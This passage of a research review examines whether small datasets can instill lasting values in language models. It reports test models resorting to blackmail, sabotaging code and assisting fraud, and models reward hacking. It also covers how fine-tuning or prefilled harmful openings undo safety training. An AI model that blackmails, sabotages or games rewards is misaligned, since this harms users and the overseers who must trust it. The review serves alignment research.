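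Sonnet 4 also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour after training on the advice than after training on scenarios that resembled the tests. Anthropic trained a later model, Sonnet 4.5, on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Most of the benefit came from the last step in producing the advice, in which Sonnet 4 reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote its response to fit that section better. Without this step, training only reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 19%. Leaving out the step that improved the users' questions made almost no difference.

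Sonnet 4 learned from responses that another copy of Sonnet 4 had written, without a better-aligned teacher. The model could already produce good advice when given the relevant passage of the constitution, and training made it reason this way more often without the passage. This looks like elicitation, but it depended on a detailed written account of what to elicit.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. More than 300 million tokens of this material lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the dataset grew. In separate experiments with a smaller model, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained on the documents answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so a model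 can learn what a character values without fully adopting those values.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating. The tests cover a limited set of scenarios, so a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work, and other developers may get different results. The limited coverage is a practical concern, because Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

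### The follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash

Researchers at Google DeepMind combined the two approaches on Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of traits they wanted the model to have, trained it on documents about a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on chats that demonstrated them. Each chat was a single exchange in which a user asked for difficult advice. The tests were quite different, and included multi-turn conversations with a deluded therapy client, tasks with pressure to break rules, and the agentic misalignment scenarios.

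The chats improved results on all the tests, with gains from mild to significant. The documents helped on most tests, often adding to the gains from the chats, but were much harder to use. The team spent many weeks without positive results, and the documents often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could recall the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. A list of traits seemed to work worse than a document that also explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to apply them, though the researchers did not test this directly.

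One of their mistakes shows how good examples can teach the wrong lesson. To instill "appropriate agency", they wrote examples in which the model asks for clarification of a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the data had almost no clear requests to show when a question was unnecessary, so the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even of "What is 1+1?" Gopher had made the same kind of error after ten samples. The team responded by using a language model to search whole datasets for patterns that no single example would reveal.

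### When other examples override the documents

If documents only change the starting odds, a few examples that clearly favour another value should reverse the documents' effect. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job in which a model assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on one set or the other. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 8,192 assignments, where the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same crew.

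In new cases where the two motives conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This result is stronger than the cheese experiment's, and the training used far more text (190 million tokens, counting repeats). But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the figures fell to 13% and 46%.

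The charter copy still knew and endorsed the charter as much as before when asked about it in conversation, but it now followed the charter less often as the fair choice got more expensive. Questions in a chat would not have revealed this change. By the definition used here, a disposition that gives way when following it gets expensive is hardly a value.

The documents gave more protection in the agentic misalignment tests. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of Qwen2.5's fine-tuning examples contradict the spec, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents. Without them, it was 65%. When 20% of the examples contradicted the spec, the rate was 67% even with the documents, the same as before any of this training.

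The effect of the charter documents also depends on the type of later training. In a smaller model, they raised the share of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheaper crew anyway.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also found that the effect of documents fades. OpenAI trained copies of a model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents, which showed well-behaved AIs for one copy and badly behaved AIs for another. After reasoning training, the copies still differed on questions close to the documents, but they scored about the same on most chat tests. On agent tests, neither differed significantly from a copy trained without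 such documents. The documents told stories about AIs and did not explain a spec, so the experiment does not directly test Li and colleagues' method.

Documents can also influence which parts of a mixed dataset a model carries over to other situations. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs give harmful advice only in a special "quarantine" mode. They then fine-tuned it in that mode on dangerous advice written in a distinctive style, such as German or Shakespearean English. Outside the mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, but it still tended to use the style. The method did not work reliably on a smaller model or a larger one. Telling the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning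 worked better.

### Two readings of the evidence

These experiments can be read as showing that good values generalize from little data, provided the examples express the values clearly. The advice dataset is the best support for this. Training on its 3 million tokens, only about four times as much text as LIMA's examples, changed how a model acted in a very different and more demanding situation. The Gemini results also support it, since chat examples alone helped on every test. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, similarly report that training on beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the areas they trained on, and that the gains lasted under adversarial pressure.

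The other reading is that a small dataset works only after someone has specified the value at length. Li and colleagues needed 41 million tokens of documents for so few demonstrations to be enough. The small advice dataset's success depended on rewriting every response to fit a detailed constitution, and Sonnet 4 had already been through a commercial developer's full training. On this view, the small dataset is the last part of a much larger specification, and the small-data argument's second premise is false.

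Neither reading fits all the results. The documents weren't always necessary, since Qwen3 reached almost the same result from examples alone once it had enough of them. Another version of the shipping experiment suggests they weren't sufficient either. Baines and colleagues used only examples that followed the charter, and these demonstrated five of its seven deciding rules. Every copy learned those five, even without the documents. On the other two rules, which appeared only in the documents, GLM-4.5-Air's success rate rose from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's rose from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone apply them.

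The model's familiarity with a value may explain the difference. Human writing is full of reasons not to blackmail people, so a few thousand good conversations can draw on what a model has already learned. Nothing in pretraining favours giving a voyage to the crew with more deferrals this quarter, so a model has to learn that rule from the new data. If this explanation is right, instilling common human values takes much less data than instilling a developer's own unusual rules. No one has tested this by teaching familiar and unfamiliar values with the same amount of data.

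A long specification can still contain little information. The rules behind the charter documents take up fewer than 200 words. Language models expanded them into about 47.5 million tokens of manuals, reports and letters, and the researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on the collection four times. The specification therefore required few bits and little human writing, but a lot of training text. Instilling values can also take a lot of skilled work, as the Google DeepMind team found during weeks of failed attempts.

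## Reasoning from a thousand examples

If familiar values take little data to instill because pretraining has covered them, abilities that pretraining has covered should take little data too. This conflicts with the small-data argument's fourth premise, that abilities need more data than values do. In early 2025, two teams cast doubt on that premise by using datasets about the size of LIMA's to elicit competition-level mathematics from pretrained models.

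### LIMO and s1

Both teams fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on hard problems with long written solutions. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, kept those on which stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 often failed, and balanced the selection across areas of mathematics. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers selected solutions that had correct answers, explained the difficult steps and included checks of the work.

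In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut a pool of 59,029 questions to 1,000. They removed most questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking wrote the reasoning. The team left wrong solutions in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged only 53.6% of the final thousand correct.

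| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 817 | 1,000 |
| Source of the reasoning | People and several models | Gemini Flash Thinking |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 16.5% → 57.1% | 26.7% → 50.0% |
| MATH500, before and after | 79.4% → 94.8% | 84.0% → 92.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), before and after | 48.0% → 66.7% | 49.0% → 56.6% |

The starting scores differ because the teams tested the same model differently. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, while Ye and colleagues averaged over sixteen answers per problem. The s1 model solved two more AIME problems, raising its score to 56.7%, when the researchers stopped it from finishing and added "Wait" to make it continue reasoning.

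LIMO scored an average of 22.9 points higher across ten tests than the model it started from, which is a lot for 817 training examples. The advertised improvement of 40.5 points is larger because it compares LIMO with a copy of the starting model that had become much worse after training on 100,000 ordinary problems.

Selection mattered more here than it seems to for chat. Training on a thousand questions drawn at random from the s1 pool gave 36.7% on AIME, four problems fewer than training on the selected thousand. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, one problem more than the selected thousand, but took 56 times as much processor time.

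To explain their result, Ye and colleagues hypothesize that where pretraining has supplied the knowledge, "sophisticated reasoning capabilities can emerge through minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations of cognitive processes". On their account, the number of examples needed depends on how complete that knowledge is and how well the examples show the model how to use it, not on how complex the task is. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest much the same and compare their result to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

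### One problem, or thirteen parameters

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained on a single problem. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer. Training on one well-chosen problem raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Another problem, about the force of wind on a sail, worked nearly as well, although its official answer was slightly wrong and the base model could already do every step but the last.

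Much of this gain came from fixing the model's output. About 40% of the base model's answers ended in repetition, which could keep it from reaching a result. When the researchers rewarded any answer that a program could read, right or wrong, the score still rose to about 65%. The remaining eight or nine points are evidence of better reasoning.

Training on a single problem also took a lot of computing, because the model made 1,024 attempts at every training step, or about two million over 2,000 steps. Results varied between models, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 40.8% to 45.8%. However, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one selected mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

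Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, kept thousands of training problems but restricted how much of the model could change. They replaced each weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the main components of $W$ itself and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. With 13 of these numbers, taking up 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on the school problems of GSM8K.

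The size of that gain is unclear. The paper's text gives the model's starting score as 76%, but its results table lists 88.2% for this model and 76.0% for a smaller one. If the table is right, the 13 parameters added only about three points. The effect is clearer on harder tests. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning on competition problems raised the average score on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, which is about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

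Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration makes the model fit every token, including irrelevant ones, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the task. They also theorize that such a small change can work because the model already has the knowledge and only has to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score.

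### Seventy-eight tasks for an agent

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, tried the same approach on agents. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 software and research tasks, repeating each until it succeeded. Fine-tuning the 355-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5 on the transcripts raised its score on the AgencyBench benchmark from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score to only 47.8%.

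The transcripts average 42,400 tokens, so the 78 examples contain about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as many as LIMA's thousand examples. AgencyBench is also close to the training data. Most of its ten tasks are in the same two fields, and one is almost identical to the query the paper prints as an illustration (building the board game Gomoku in stages, up to a computer opponent).

On other benchmarks the improvement was small. Xiao and colleagues report a rise from 43.0% to 57.2% with tools, but this average includes AgencyBench. The other seven scores averaged 42.1% before training and 45.6% after. Without the tools, the average rose from 48.7% to about 50%. The 78 examples evidently taught the model a particular way of working, but they are weak evidence that a small dataset can instill a general ability to act as an agent.

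### The parity objection

These experiments weaken the argument that values are simple because a thousand examples can instill them. Fine-tuning on 817 problems succeeded in competition mathematics, which plainly isn't simple. Those problems could not have taught the model the algebra, geometry and number theory it used. More likely, the model had learned the mathematics earlier and the examples got it to reason at length. If so, success with a small dataset shows how much the model had already learned rather than how simple the target is, whether the target is a value or an ability.

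Ye and colleagues found direct support for this when they trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data was weaker, particularly in mathematics and code. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer one. The target and the examples were identical, so the difference must come from what the models had learned before this training.

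The dataset sizes are similar too. LIMO and s1 both fall within the range of the automated researchers' median training set sizes for correcting bad behaviour. This similarity also weakens Pope's argument that AI systems will become aligned before they become dangerous.

The parallel with LIMA is imperfect, because LIMA started from a base model. LIMO, s1 and LIMI all started from models already trained as assistants or agents, so earlier post-training had already developed some of the ability. Wang and colleagues partly fill this gap by also training a general base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its MATH500 score rose from 3.2% to 43.6% after training on one problem, and to 57.2% after training on 1,209. But Qwen's pretraining data may have included very similar problems, so a base model with documented training data would make a better test.

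### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A defender of the premise can reply that a thousand examples do not produce the best reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 79.8% on the AIME problems on which s1 scored 50.0%. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples distilled from R1 scored 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match that. LIMO also used R1 to help select problems and write solutions, so it benefited from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done.

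This reply depends on comparing a first round of training in values with a finished ability, but developers also use far more than a thousand examples to make finished assistants safe. It also assumes that reinforcement learning adds something the base model lacks, which researchers dispute.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that assumption by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

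$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. With one attempt, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On a set of undergraduate science problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

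Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but reduces the range of problems it can solve. They also found that distillation can give a student model new ways of reasoning. LIMO and s1 both used solutions written by other models, so their examples may have taught new reasoning as well as elicited existing abilities.

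Several later studies support the elicitation view. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. As in Meng and colleagues' experiment, a few of the trained model's tokens made most of the difference. Using them at about 4% of positions in the base model's solutions recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly amplifies lines of reasoning that already dominate in its earliest stages. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that the training changes which outputs a model favours but leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors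 mostly unchanged.

Other studies have found gains that Yue and colleagues' totals could hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems it could not solve at first, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that are absent early in training and present by the end.

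Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex abilities by improving the simple skills that make them up. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Training would then have made the full solution practical by improving steps the model could already do.

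Most of the improvement in these experiments looks like elicitation, though training seems to have added some new ability too. The experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of reinforcement learning, and Yue and colleagues think training on a larger scale or on tasks with many rounds of interaction could add more. The reply therefore has some force at the upper end of ability, but it doesn't explain why the first large gains in mathematics need so few examples if abilities take extensive training to instill.

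### Narrow gains and second stages

Another reply is that small-data gains in reasoning are fragile, because they depend on the base model and may not extend beyond the kind of problem in the training set. They do depend on the base model. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters failed at questions about cause and effect both before and after reinforcement learning, while larger ones often improved. The evidence on whether gains extend to other kinds of problems is mixed. LIMI's gains were narrow. LIMO, whose training data contained no Chinese, went from 27.3% to 75.4% on problems from a Chinese school competition, but gained less than four points on Minerva.

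Values have the same weaknesses. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples made Llama 2 7B give more harmful responses, and the harmlessness that Claude models learned in chats did not carry over to their work as agents. The reply is therefore no reason to treat values and abilities differently, and the dependence on the base model is what we would expect if the parity objection is right.

A more promising reply is that values may not need a second stage. A developer can keep improving a model's ability indefinitely, because there is always a harder mathematics problem. But a model that reliably tries to be honest may have little left to learn about trying to be honest. This fits Hilton's suggestion that "be intent aligned" contains very little information for a capable model. The best evidence for it is that Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misaligned behaviour using a small advice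 dataset.

However, that model was already a finished commercial assistant. Acting on a value also takes ability. When LIMA suggested a medicine for the neighbour's barking dog, it may have had the right values but failed to recognize what the user was planning. Models that work on harder tasks will face harder cases of this kind.

If values do need a second stage, it could cost more than the first. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics because a program can check millions of answers at almost no cost, but no program can check as reliably whether a model gave a client honest advice.

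### What a fair comparison would require

None of these studies compares a value and an ability under the same conditions. Raghavendra and colleagues come closest with their work on mathematics and following instructions, but following instructions is not a value in the sense used here.

A fair test would start from one base model with documented pretraining data. Researchers would choose an ability, such as fixing faulty programs, and a value that requires a sacrifice, such as admitting that an assigned program doesn't work even when that means failing the task. They would build both datasets by the same procedure, with the same teacher or none, and train separate copies of the model on 10, 100, 1,000 and more examples until neither score improved. They would have to count tokens and sampled attempts as well as examples, because counting only examples would greatly understate how much training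 data LIMI's 78 transcripts and Wang and colleagues' single problem provided.

Since raw scores on the two tests would not be comparable, researchers could measure how much of the possible improvement each dataset achieves. If $s(n)$ is the score after $n$ examples and $s^*$ the score at which the curve levels off, that share is

$$g(n) = \frac{s(n)-s(0)}{s^*-s(0)}.$$

For instance, if the most s1 could score on AIME were 72.6%, the score of the model trained on 800,000 examples, then its thousand examples would have achieved about half of the possible improvement. Researchers should also report the ceilings, because a value is not easy to instill in any useful sense if the model's adherence to it quickly levels off at 60%.

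If the value reached 90% of its possible improvement with far fewer examples than the ability, that would support the fourth premise. But it would not show that the value is simple, because pretraining might have prepared the model better for one target than for the other. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat the test on base models whose pretraining text contained different amounts of mathematics and of writing about right and wrong. Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave the same 817 problems to an older model.

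## How deep the change goes and whether it lasts

Pretraining may explain why a few examples can produce a value, but the small-data argument also depends on that value lasting. Researchers who call the effects of alignment training "shallow" or "deep" often measure different things, so the same change can look deep on one test and shallow on another. Some look at which part of a response the training changes, and others at which part of the network. Some train the model further to see whether the new behaviour survives. Others ask whether the training affects how a model reasons or only how it words its answers.

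### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1% without any further training. The base model had already learned that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

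Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. To see whether it had, the researchers took harmful answers to the instructions and compared the chat model with its base model at each position $k$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

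where $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ the answer so far, and $v$ each token that could come next. $D_k$ is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, a pattern similar to the one Lin and colleagues found with ordinary prompts. Once an answer had begun harmfully, the chat model often continued it. It did so in 42% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57% when there were forty.

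Standard training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful response. Human-written example responses don't start explaining how to commit a burglary and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, so a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful beginnings that would get a low score.

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing cases by fine-tuning the chat model on 256 examples in which a refusal could come after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's helpfulness. The rate at which the model continued a harmful answer fell to 2.8% when the first five tokens were already written and to 4.5% when the first forty were. Its win rate on a benchmark of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also partly protected against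 attacks unlike its examples. On prompts that a program had optimized to defeat refusals, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

The order of training examples can matter too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the data in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of a response, averaged across three models. The concentration of safety training's effect in the first tokens therefore depends on the training method, and developers can reduce it.

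### Why thin and cheap are different claims

A change is thin if little of a model's processing or behaviour depends on it, which is separate from how much data, computing or work the change takes to make. People who say that a thousand examples add only a thin layer often don't separate the two. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on about 3 million preference pairs, but the change was still thin in one respect, because the model's refusals were concentrated in the opening words. The 256 additional examples made the change deeper with far less data, although they started from a model that had already learned to refuse.

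The size of a change is also separate from how deep it goes. The output-layer adjustment that reproduced Llama 2 Chat's safety was large but acted only at the last step of processing. Morris and colleagues changed just 13 numbers and made a model better at working through competition problems.

A small change can have a large effect when it redirects something the model already computes. Suppose a model already represents whether a request is harmful, but this representation has little influence on what it writes after the first sentence. Training would then only have to strengthen the connection between that representation and the model's choice of later tokens, not teach it what harm is. That might take few examples and change few parameters.

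There is some evidence that a model can continue a harmful answer while having the information needed to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm get clearer as a harmful answer goes on. The researchers could read these signs well only after inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The signal was much weaker in the model's states at the tokens of the answer itself.

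It is less clear where in the network the relevant changes occur. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites studies that trace safety behaviour to a few directions in a model's internal states or to small circuits. Laubrock's experiment on negated statements pointed to the middle layers. A change in either place could affect many kinds of response, but its location alone doesn't show that it does.

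### The pull of pretraining

A small amount of further fine-tuning can undo safety training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because pretraining uses much more data than safety training. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text. Because more probable tokens take fewer bits to store, training a model to predict a dataset is equivalent to training it to compress it.

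A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to make room for new data, it loses least overall by doing worse on a small dataset, because there is little of that text to store. Let $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{align}}$ be the loss of compression, per unit of text, on the pretraining and alignment data when a small third dataset is added. Ji and colleagues derive that

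$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{align}}}{\Delta_{\text{pre}}} \propto \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the softer spring stretches further, and a small dataset behaves like a soft spring. For LIMA, the ratio on the right is about 1.9 million.

That number shouldn't be read as a forecast of how quickly LIMA would lose its fine-tuned behavior. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers call its main theoretical limitation. It also treats the model as if it compressed all three datasets together, although developers train on them one after another. The argument applies to anything a model learns from a small dataset, including the mathematical reasoning that LIMO elicited, so it gives no reason to think values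 are especially fragile.

The experiments test two predictions. One, called resistance, is that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. The researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' responses (forwards) and later versions on earlier versions' responses (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower error for all three base models and all three datasets, including the general-purpose Alpaca. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so the earlier responses may have been easier to predict.

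The other prediction is rebound, meaning that a model trained further from its pretrained state returns faster. In one test, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews scored higher before the negative training, but their scores fell faster once it began. The decline slowed as the models approached their original behaviour. Tests of safe conversation gave similar results. Rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

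This is awkward for a developer who hopes to make a value last by adding examples. It also seems to conflict with the compression argument, which implies that the effects of a larger alignment dataset should last better.

### Why narrow training wears off faster

Huang and colleagues offer a more detailed account, in which the pull back depends on the model's current state and on how varied its aligned responses are. Let $s$ be the probability that a response turns out aligned. Let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ at some position in responses that turn out aligned, $b_i$ its probability in those that don't, and $p_i$ its probability in the new training data. In the simplest case, which considers one position and ignores how training on one prompt affects answers to others, a training step changes $s$ in proportion to

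$$s(1-s)\left[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i \;-\; \sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,\pi_i\right], \qquad \pi_i = s\,a_i + (1-s)\,b_i.$$

The first sum, which the researchers call the driving force, depends on whether the training data looks more like aligned or misaligned responses. The rest, including its minus sign, is the rebound force, which comes from the model's own probabilities. If aligned and misaligned responses use different tokens, the rebound force becomes

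$$-s\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-s)\sum_i b_i^2.$$

A sum of squared probabilities is larger when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. For example, a model might respond safely 90% of the time, with its unsafe responses spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound force is −0.89 if every safe response uses the same token, but only −0.08 if the safe responses are also spread evenly over ten tokens. A stock refusal is therefore much easier to undo than a varied set of responses. The formula also fits the film-review result, because the pull backwards grows with $s$.

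To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four safety datasets, ranging from a fixed refusal template to responses in many styles. Training on the narrower sets produced less safe models. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on narrower sets also lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training had nothing to do with safety. These results suggest that LIMA's 13 refusals, which Zhou and colleagues wrote in a single tone, are a poor basis for lasting behaviour, although Huang and colleagues did not test LIMA.

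Models can drift back towards an earlier state after being trained into bad behaviour as well as good. Those that the researchers had trained to misbehave returned towards normal after a few steps of training on harmless data.

Training can leave a trace even after a model returns to its old behaviour. The researchers trained models towards a behaviour, trained them back to roughly their original scores, and then repeated the first kind of training. Models with more of the initial training relearned the behaviour faster, even though their scores matched at the start of the last stage. Elasticity alone does not explain this difference. A behavioural test can therefore miss a disposition, good or bad, that a little training would bring back.

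The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't measure its two forces directly, and measuring them would be impractical in a large model. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, and the researchers are unsure whether it holds at industrial scale.

### Evidence that training can last

If models drift towards what they learned in pretraining, developers could try changing what pretraining teaches. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, an opinion piece without experiments, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose doing this from the first token. They call values added after pretraining a coating and suggest rewriting the whole training corpus as the experiences of a single narrator, so that a model learns facts and values together. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from a similar expectation, that values present from the start may persist better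 than values added at the end. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that starting this early may not be necessary, because documents about well-behaved AI worked nearly as well when added in the last 1% of base training. Tice and colleagues found that the benefit survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but they did not test reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of training on documents survive reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage on tests of the constitution and on a broader assessment of behaviour. This is good evidence that the effects of document training can last, but the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness,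 so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The experiment is weaker evidence that the effects would survive training that is unrelated to a value or rewards violating it.

Results from other kinds of later training are less consistent. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, training on documents about reward hacking increased or decreased the behavior, depending on the documents, and the change often persisted through further training. But when OpenAI gave models reasoning training, most of the effect of its documents about AI disappeared. Baines and colleagues describe the evidence on robustness as mixed. The studies differed in both their documents and their later training, so it is hard to tell which explains the different results.

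Reinforcement learning may also make good behaviour harder to remove. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with situations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. They later trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three general tests of alignment fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those of a comparison model fell by 0.27 to 0.46. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

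The same study includes a cleaner comparison that uses prompts instead of further training. The researchers told both models, which had received the same amount of reinforcement learning, to act as a medical adviser who gives poor guidance. The average score fell from 0.455 to 0.336 for the model trained on beneficial traits and from 0.395 to 0.144 for the other model. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both about equally, so the training had not simply made the first model ignore its prompts.

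### From beliefs to values

A value that lasts may still affect only what a model says. Research on beliefs offers a way to test for more. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models false facts and asked how deeply the models believed them. They used three criteria:

- **Generality.** The model uses the fact in tasks that are only indirectly related to it.
- **Robustness.** The belief survives challenges and the model's own scrutiny.
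- **Internal representation.** The model represents the fact in the same way as statements it learned to be true in pretraining.

One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested generality by asking the model for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested robustness by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by using another model to generate arguments against the false fact over four turns.

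Stating the fact in a prompt was enough to make the models apply it broadly, but they often abandoned it under pressure. After training on 40,000 varied documents mixed with ordinary web text, they usually kept the belief and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Making them reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the belief either.

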